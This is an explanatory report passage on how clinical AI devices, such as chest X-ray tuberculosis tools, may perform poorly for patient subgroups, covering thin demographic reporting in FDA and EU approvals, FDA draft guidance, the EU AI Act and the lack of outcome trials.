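Walston and colleagues calculate how low a chest X-ray product's sensitivity could be for particular groups of patients, given its average sensitivity of 84%. Assuming that each group's share of the cases equals its share of the patients, sensitivity could be as low as 66% for women, who made up 47% of the patients, and zero for a group that made up 14%. These are mathematical limits, not estimates of how the product performs.

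Many studies also have too few patients to settle the question, even if they published more results. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a study needs 139 patients with the disease in each group. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, a study comparing men and women needs nearly 2,800 patients. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small.

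Public records at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, contain even less information. A review cited by *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* found that fewer than 4% of FDA-approved AI devices reported race or ethnicity. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that 95.5% of devices gave no demographic characteristics for the patients studied, and 91.3% no assessment of bias.

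Disclosure has improved somewhat. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. All these figures come from public summaries, which may leave out tests that a manufacturer submitted to the FDA. Manufacturers may therefore have done more testing than doctors and patients can find out about.

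Reporting is also incomplete outside the United States. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) covers 36 eye-imaging products, 35 of which were approved in the EU. Seven had no published evidence of their performance. Only 21% of the evaluations of the others recorded ethnicity.

### What the rules ask for

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for AI devices. It recommends test data that represent the intended patients, and an analysis of performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race, disease severity and imaging equipment. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The FDA notes that a misleading cue can go unnoticed if it is present in both the training and test data.

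The guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. The agency moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, emphasizes subgroup analysis. It applies to publications and does not determine whether a product can be sold.

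The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems that it classes as high-risk to use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also look for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent them. The system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and its instructions must state its accuracy. The Act sets no minimum worst-group accuracy. Under strict conditions, it allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which partly addresses the difficulty of getting group labels.

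### Evidence from clinical use

Few authorized AI medical devices have gone through trials that could show how they affect patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices, and for only 3 of the 1,059 in radiology, the field with the most research on group failures.

Yang and colleagues and Lotfinia and colleagues both tested their models on stored images. A trial of a robust training method or an adjusted threshold would also have to measure what doctors do with the model's answers. If doctors already double-check its negative results for some patients, a gap in the model's sensitivity may cause less harm than expected. If they trust it equally for everyone, patients in the worst group bear the full harm of its errors.
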